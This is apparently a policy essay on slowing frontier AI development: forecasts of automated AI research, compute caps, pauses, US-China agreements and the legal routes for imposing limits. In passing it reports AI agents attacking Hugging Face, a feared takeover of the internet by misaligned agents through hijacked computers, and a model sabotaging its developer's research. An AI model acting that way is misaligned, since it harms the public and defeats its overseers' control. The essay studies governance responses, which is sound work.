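In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but questions what a lead is supposed to achieve. Amodei has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Bauschard replies that this argument leaves open which capabilities matter, how large the lead has to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI might escape human control, because winning the race doesn't help if the winner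 can't control the AI.

In September, President Trump told reporters that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", as Condon reported. But a large lead would also let the US slow down without falling behind, so Trump's description of the race supports Parrack's conclusion at least as well as his own.

### How much time the lead buys

The AI Futures Project and Forethought both think the US can slow AI development for a time without losing its lead, but they disagree about how long. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic slowdown to gain "at most a year or so", roughly the time China would need to catch up after an American halt. Dean and Larsen think the US needs something more durable in place before its lead runs out, such as an agreement with China.

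Parrack thinks the US has more room to slow down because its compute lead is several years long. Parrack sets no maximum length for pacing, but on this argument the US could match China's research speed, and keep pacing, for as long as it kept its compute advantage. Matching the speed of China's strongest lab would require a looser cap than 15%, and the cap would have to be much looser if China pooled its compute. At 15%, the US would probably lose ground slowly, unless Chinese labs depended heavily on American models.

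The two groups also worry about different things. Parrack asks whether the US would stay strong enough economically and militarily, and having nine times as many AI workers could help with that even if Chinese models were just as good. The AI Futures Project mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover. An American compute advantage wouldn't make Chinese AI any safer, so if China reached dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, the extra time would end even if the US still had far more chips. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's view of the risk would therefore be safer planning for about a year, while someone mainly concerned with American power could reasonably plan for longer.

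## When limits would start and what would follow them

If a domestic slowdown can gain only about a year, its timing matters a lot. In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly Automated Coder, which it defined as the point where a company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI. Some members thought starting right away would clearly be good in expectation, while others thought it would be neutral or weakly good. They all wanted immediate pilots, especially of a minimum of 5 to 20% of compute for safety, so that stricter limits would be ready when needed.

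By November the group wanted companies to start pacing as soon as possible. This change came mostly from a new forecast, since the group had already written in August that immediate pacing seemed good if Automated Coder was very near.

### Forecasts for Automated Coder

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) published new forecasts, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

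| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A simple version of the August method starts from how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated this speedup at 2x, expected the part above 1x to double every five months, and thought Automated Coder would need about 20x. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for Automated Coder. The 2x estimate relied partly on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

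In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI. On 10 November, all of them said it would probably arrive in 2027 if there were no deliberate slowdown. An AI that can replace the researchers should also be able to do their software engineering, so this forecast implies that Automated Coder would probably arrive by 2027 too.

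The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even its most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

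The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI sped up progress by a factor of at most about 1.5. The group described its analysis of why the earlier model failed as highly preliminary.

### Starting before or at Automated Coder

Starting limits early delays Automated Coder but adds less time to the takeoff after it. The table applies a 15% cap to the hypothetical company, using Gan's equation and compute growth of 2.2 times a year. In the full-speed baseline, Automated Coder arrives in November 2027 (Kokotajlo's August median) and an 18-month takeoff follows.

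| | No cap | Cap from January 2027 | Cap from Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder arrives | November 2027 | July 2028 | November 2027 |
| Takeoff lasts | 18 months | 25 months | 30 months |
| Takeoff ends | May 2029 | August 2030 | May 2030 |

Compared with the later start, the early start delays the end of takeoff by three more months but makes takeoff five months shorter. On these numbers, someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes after Automated Coder should prefer the later start. But if Automated Coder would arrive in April 2027 at full speed, the early start shortens takeoff by only two months, so the choice matters much less.

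The AI Futures Project also had practical reasons to start early. A government that plans to wait might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when AI passes a more dangerous one. Starting early also sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. A cap that never starts gains nothing, so these reasons seem stronger than the three extra months.

### Waiting for a threshold

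The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes preparing now and slowing down only if AI research crosses a defined threshold. Under its plan, published on 6 August, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that work to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. The safety work could include research on the models themselves or on society's defences against them.

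Lifland calls this kind of approach conditional pacing. Lifland's example of unconditional pacing is a 10% cap throughout takeoff. IFP's version could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does now, but it is meant to prevent weekly or daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

IFP thought the evidence justified preparation but was too uncertain to justify much more. As of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities, but Anthropic's own tests did. Even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, for example if companies ran short of training data. IFP therefore wanted early measures to be cheap or useful even if the risks never appeared. It also wanted them to target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising more cautious companies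 and countries, or creating a regulator that someone was likely to misuse.

A 15% cap from January 2027 would help existing AI spread, since it would give customers more chips. But it would restrict harmless capabilities research as well as dangerous work, and a lot could be lost if automation turned out not to speed anything up. IFP's 23 preparatory measures carry less of that risk. They include a data centre whose workloads outsiders can fully verify, better intelligence on foreign AI, and tighter controls on chips.

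A threshold could also help people with different forecasts agree, because those who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can expect the limit never to apply. But it is hard to tell when a company has crossed the threshold. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's eleven-week study couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the study's range was 1.3 to 3 times. The group's November forecast gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so a few months of measurement and argument could use up much of the time available. A low threshold would help, but it would make the plan more like an immediate cap.

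### Amodei's case for slowing down without a pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has supported a slowdown since September 2026. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable group of agents that was just as misaligned could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

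Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of more capable ones. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In the essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that "with the right choices" people could make the risks of AI very small. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Amodei proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model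 over safety concerns* that the pacing principle means blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Like IFP's plan, this is conditional pacing.

Anthropic has already postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, assuming other research continues as before. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of capabilities researchers to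 alignment and safety work, which could add to the delay.

Even so, by Lifland's estimates this delay and the proposed 60- to 90-day waiting period would gain less than half a year, compared with the year or two Amodei wanted in September. The thresholds would have to provide most of the remaining time.

### Lifland's case for a pause

Lifland replied the next day with two main disagreements, the first about how far a domestic slowdown can reduce risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the work.

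Lifland acknowledged that Amodei never explicitly says a domestic slowdown would be enough, but inferred that he thinks so because the essay rarely mentions international coordination. That inference may go too far, since Amodei's September plan ends with global coordination and the November essay repeats it. Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that well-run companies and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

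Gan's model gives some support to Lifland. The best rules Gan tested reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to about 50%, or from 25% to about 14%, and neither result is "very small". However, these results depend on Gan's assumptions about the starting risks and how well safety research works, and Amodei would presumably choose more optimistic values.

The second disagreement was about a pause, which Lifland wants partly to show China that the US is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

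A pause uses up the US lead faster than a cap does. If China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, a six-month pause for talks that failed would use up roughly half of the lead. The US would then have less time for the slower development that Lifland wants as a fallback.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a unilateral pause, in which one frontier company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. The company could define the pause around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Irving concedes that, to decide whether to resume, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

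### The politics of different kinds of pacing

Amodei, IFP and Lifland all say they want to pace AI, but only Lifland wants an immediate pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that such vague use of the term confuses the politics. Opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, while supporters promise benefits that their policies wouldn't deliver. Defending any of the flawed mechanisms for pacing is much harder than supporting pacing in general.

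Leicht considers a pause a blunder, because AI development would later resume from a worse position. Pacing means going faster when security and society's defences are good enough, and slower when more progress would overwhelm institutions. By this definition, Amodei and IFP propose pacing. Lifland's first step is a pause. A constant 15% cap is between the two, because it slows companies but doesn't adjust to how well prepared anyone is.

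These differences affect who is likely to support each policy. A pause requires companies to stop their main research for a benefit that many people doubt. A compute cap gives customers more service immediately, so businesses that use AI might welcome it, but investors who paid for research chips might not. A threshold requires little at first, so it is the easiest to agree to, but companies will have the most reason to fight it when it starts to apply.

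Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon in any case, whether because recursive self-improvement alarms them or because AI keeps causing incidents. Without a workable mechanism ready, they would adopt a flawed one. IFP has a similar worry and gives the example of a broad ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also leave less compute for everyone who uses AI.

### What the extra time is for

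Improving security is the most urgent use of the time. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Security needs to improve before such a model exists, which means within months under the November forecast.

Safety research has no such clear end point. Amodei thinks the extra time for it could be enough by itself, while Lifland thinks it would mostly give governments a chance to arrange more time.

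Dean and Larsen also take the second view, and would use the year that a 15% cap might gain to set up an international regime. The US and China have made a start on one. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei praised. IFP would use the existing talks to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to check compliance, but these measures, like the hotline, would fall far short of a limit on training.

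### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project prefers the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and China slow AI development together and continue under shared rules. Companies publish all their AI research, and the countries modify chips so that the chips can only run models, not train them. The participants resume building more capable models in January 2030, once they are confident they can prevent theft (Larsen, 2026). If they weren't confident, they could stay paused.

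Plan S, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is stricter. Larsen describes it as an indefinite halt to all progress in frontier capabilities, intended to last at least a few years. Depending on the version, development could resume after progress in alignment, the invention of a reliable lie detector, or the use of technology to make people more intelligent.

Larsen also describes a version of Plan A in which the US would first regulate its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of takeover to an acceptable level, then seek an agreement later if other countries hadn't done the same. The group's August proposal is similar, but Larsen expected this version to need a long slowdown, and the group doesn't think the US has time for one on its own.

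An international agreement could gain years or even decades, which would give regulators time to develop difficult rules, such as a limit on each company's risk. It would also make it easier to decide what level of risk to aim for, because the rules would cover China's models too. But it would take longer to arrange than domestic limits. For example, the US government can choose auditors for American companies by itself, but it would have to agree with China on the auditors for an international agreement.

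Checking compliance would also be harder, because a government can tamper with hardware and hide data centres in ways that an AI company probably can't. The AI Futures Project therefore wants countries to develop devices that monitor the network traffic between chips, and to act early to keep chips from ending up outside any agreement. Without these devices, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips, which would also cut off service to customers.

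### Unused compute if an agreement collapses

A long agreement also creates a danger that grows with time. Countries would keep a large stock of chips away from capabilities research, and they could quickly switch those chips back if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson calls this compute "dry tinder" in a Forethought newsletter critique that Larsen discusses.

The danger of abandoning a limit depends on the rule. If the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips abandoned a constant 15% cap, research would go from 15% to 66% of its compute, a 4.4-fold increase, no matter when this happened. In Gan's equation, research would then go about twice as fast. But a long agreement would probably have to hold research well below a constant share, because the total number of chips keeps growing. If it fixed research at 15,000 chips while the company's stock grew 2.2 times a year, the jump would be much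 larger.

| Agreement collapses after | Chips available for research | Increase in research compute | Increase in research speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 145,000 | 10x | 3x |
| 2 years | 319,000 | 21x | 5x |
| 5 years | 3.4 million | 227x | 15x |

Growth would probably slow over five years, so the last row is a high-end estimate. Still, the longer the agreement lasted, the more each country could gain by leaving first. Both countries would know this, which could make the agreement less stable.

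*AI 2040* proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", which the AI Futures Project considers less important for domestic pacing. Judging by the name, each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement failed. This might deter both from leaving, but it would also give them a new way to harm each other in a crisis.

Larsen suggests changing Plan A so that it slows AI mainly by limiting compute itself, which would be easier to enforce. Another option is an arms control treaty that limits how many chips each country owns or adds. With fewer chips in the world, fewer could be switched back to research. But fewer would also be available for customers and safety research, and the US would have to give up some of the compute that Parrack counts as its main advantage over China.

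## Who could impose the limits

In August, the AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require companies to pace "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". This was mainly a practical point, and the group said less about the law. It acknowledged that some of its proposals might need approval from Congress, and that an agency with the power to compel audits might too. It also thought states or the companies themselves could plausibly enforce some of the limits.

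### The Defense Production Act

The group mentions the Defense Production Act only briefly, as a way to control the supply of compute. Congress passed the act in 1950 to speed up military production and later extended it to emergencies and critical infrastructure. Several of its powers could be relevant to pacing AI development.

| Power | What it allows | Possible use for pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Making a company fill defence orders before others | Reserving compute for cyber defence |
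| Allocation | Directing materials, services and facilities to national defence | Assigning chips to approved uses |
| Information | Demanding records and reports | Requiring compute disclosures |
| Voluntary agreements | Giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out an approved agreement | A joint compute cap |

The power to demand information has the clearest precedent. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report large training runs and safety test results, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A president could probably use it again to demand reports like those in VCAD, but the reports alone wouldn't slow development.

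The Defense Production Act's powers to issue priority orders and allocate resources are meant to secure more supplies for national defence, whereas a pause would reduce output. The government could perhaps reserve 10,000 of the hypothetical company's 100,000 chips to protect power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks. But the company could divert those chips from serving customers and continue its research as before. To slow the research, the order would have to control the other 90,000 chips too, and it's doubtful that the act allows this. Congress also has to renew most of these powers periodically.

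### Emergency powers after *Learning Resources*

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate certain international economic transactions, as The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) explains. A company that runs experiments on its own chips in Texas isn't obviously taking part in an international transaction. The government might point to the company's foreign investors or customers, but that would require a very broad reading of the law.

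The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) makes it riskier to stretch the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in this way. President Trump had claimed that the act's power to "regulate" importation let him impose tariffs of any size on any country. On 20 February the Court ruled 6–3 that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

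The ruling doesn't directly forbid a pause, because a pause isn't a tax. It does seem to rule out using the act to impose a steeply rising tax on research compute, which one earlier proposal combined with a hard cap. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote, in a passage Lawfare quotes, that a president who claims such extraordinary power "must identify clear congressional authorization". Only some justices joined the part of the opinion that applies this principle, the major questions doctrine, according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*. Still, a president who used a few general words in a 1977 law to halt a whole industry's research would face the same objection.

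### The June 2026 export order

Export controls are the only power the government has already used against frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so it shut down both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to 13 June. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models a few days later.

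Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. Export law normally covers goods and technology that leave the country, but Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the weights of these models stay on American servers and people abroad only access them remotely.

The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule is hard to apply to a hosted model, because a dangerous answer that the model hasn't yet written is only potentially available, and the department's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count. The department could instead have put the models on its control list, but it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Phillips-Robins,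 a legal expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

Even if the order was lawful, it gave the government little control over the pace of research, though it affected work inside AI companies because it covered foreign employees. Suppose 40% of a company's researchers were foreign nationals and had to stop work entirely. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would fall to about 76% of its former speed, compared with about 51% under a 15% compute cap. In practice the effect would be smaller, because those researchers could still use older models. American researchers could keep using the newest ones, along with any AI agents they supervised, and the company could use all its chips for research. The effect would also shrink as AI did more of the work.

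The June federal order supports the AI Futures Project's claim in one respect, because it took two leading models off the market within a day and Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to rule. Companies may also cooperate when the government has no clear power to make them, as six did when they promised the White House they would hire safety auditors.

A president could probably get a short pause in a similar way. The administration would first have to change its policy, because its June executive order bars mandatory licensing of frontier models, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes. A year-long cap would be harder, since companies and their investors would have more reason and more time to sue. If a judge blocked the cap halfway through, companies could move their chips back to research all at once.

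### Three bills in Congress

A new law would provide a firmer basis for limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

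| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Main approach | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Safety standards, including for internal use |
| Could limit capability growth | No | No | Yes |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |

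MONITOR would turn the government's improvised control over releases into a formal licensing system. But a company could still use an unreleased model for its own research, as it could under the export order. SAFE would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. A deployment lag has to apply to internal use too.

SAFE is also the only one of the three that directly addresses pacing. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could make companies specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could probably use this power to impose a cap like Dean and Larsen's. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

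The wording leaves some doubt about who would choose the limits. If a company only had to specify a limit and keep to it, the company could choose one that hardly affected its plans. To impose a 15% cap, a regulator would need the power to set the limit.

SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if the president signed it at the start of January 2027, CAISI couldn't limit capability growth until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. If the hypothetical company's stock of chips grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, it would have about 326,000 by July 2028. A 15% cap would leave it 49,000 of them for capabilities research, compared with 66,000 in January 2027. At the same growth rate, it would be back to 66,000 within about five months.

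Hashim and colleagues don't give start dates for the other two bills. Both rely on a regulator that doesn't exist yet, so neither is likely to produce working evaluations soon after it passes.

SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halting orders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this as targeted authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power would help if a company caught a model sabotaging its research, but it's poorly suited to slowing a whole industry before anyone has identified a dangerous model.

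Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a similar emergency power, with prompt review by a judge. Review would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, though a company could use it to delay a justified order.

Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

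### Banning self-improving AI

Other members of Congress want to ban some kinds of AI development outright. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

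Recursive self-improvement is hard to define for a ban. California governor Gavin Newsom's office describes it as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Under that definition, a company might avoid a ban by having one employee approve each training run. A law could instead cover any AI that helps build a better one, but that would include the coding agents that already write most of Anthropic's code.

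An uncertain boundary is less of a problem under a compute cap, because a company can still run a misclassified experiment within its allowance. Under a ban, the same mistake could make the experiment a crime, and courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid. SAFE avoids some of this problem by letting a regulator set the required level of human oversight and raise it as AI takes over more of the work.

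### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January, which improves the chances of all these proposals. But Congress may still move slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

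A bill that passes Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Since President Trump opposes slowing down, supporters would probably need many Republican votes to pass a binding limit. SAFE is the only bipartisan bill of the three, with one Republican sponsor. A federal compute cap in 2027 looks unlikely on present evidence, though another major incident could change that quickly.

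### California's compute cap

The closest match to the AI Futures Project's plan is a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

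Companies would also publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. This is close to VCAD, with a cap and a deployment lag added. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them.

The cap's effect depends on which research it covers. Dean and Larsen's cap includes all capabilities research, whether by people or AI systems. If California counted only AI-driven research, a 15% cap might not have affected Anthropic in July, when such work took about 12% of its research compute. This narrower cap would start to limit research as AI took over more of it, but auditors would have to decide how much human involvement exempted an experiment.

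California could act sooner than Congress. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation in January. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, but an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, could take effect as soon as the governor signed it. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another proposal, which would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

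A state limit would be easier to challenge than a federal one. Companies could argue that California was regulating research in data centres in other states. They could also move more of their business out of California. Congress could override the state law, although none of the three main federal bills would do so.

California can take companies to court under existing law. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its model tests. A settlement could restrict how OpenAI trains or uses models, but it would not apply to other companies.

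### Agreements between companies

Companies could act without waiting for any government. Each can slow its own research, as Anthropic did when it postponed a training run. An agreement among rivals to slow down together raises a legal problem, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

An agreement among AI companies not to spend more than 15% of compute on capabilities research would limit competition to build better products. The Justice Department objected to something similar in 1969, when it sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled. A good motive may not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

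AI companies could argue that their agreement was different, since it would restrict a dangerous activity while giving customers more compute. A court might accept this, but a company that lost a private lawsuit could have to pay three times the damages. That risk could deter companies even if they expected to win.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit over calls to slow AI, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, since similar opinions or behaviour aren't enough. Companies can also generally jointly ask the government for regulation without breaking antitrust law, which should protect the July letter. A court would have much more to examine if the companies jointly capped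 their compute.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer to share information about dangerous behaviour or agree on how to measure compute. It would be less useful for a cap, because customers could still sue even if regulators promised not to.

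The Defense Production Act may offer a way round this. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies, and reached a final agreement about three months after a public meeting. Using it for a pacing agreement would be much less conventional. The attorney general would also have to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

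Companies could also act separately. Each could announce its own cap, publish audited figures and say it would review the cap in six months. Rivals could copy the idea without an agreement. But a company that promised to keep its cap only if two named rivals did the same would be closer to making an agreement.

### Matching the limits to the routes

The estimates below assume that each route succeeds and that no court blocks it.

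| Limit | Fastest route | Route with legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Separate company commitments, within weeks; a government-sponsored agreement, at least three months | California's bill, during 2027 or in January 2028; SAFE, 18 months after it becomes law |
| Deployment lag | Separate company commitments, immediately | The same two bills, on the same dates |
| Risk threshold | Emergency orders against individual models, soon after SAFE becomes law | SAFE's standards and evaluators, at least 18 months after it becomes law |

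Enforcing a compute cap requires auditing as well as legal authority. The AI Futures Project suggests choosing auditors and negotiating their access in advance so enforcement could start quickly. It thinks that if the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and giving them legal protection might be sufficient to check how companies divided their compute. A government could therefore start with a simple cap and improve the accounting later.

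A deployment lag is the easiest limit for a company to adopt alone, because the company can keep using all its chips for research and releasing models. It is also the limit the government could most nearly impose through export controls, by barring foreign researchers from using a new model for nine months. But that would divide a company's staff by nationality and leave its American researchers free to use the model, so a law that applied to everyone would work much better.

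A binding risk threshold would take longest to impose. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies, but Congress would still have to authorise a numerical limit, and the government would have to find people who can estimate the risk. Until then, regulators could use evaluators' warnings to justify halting a particular model.
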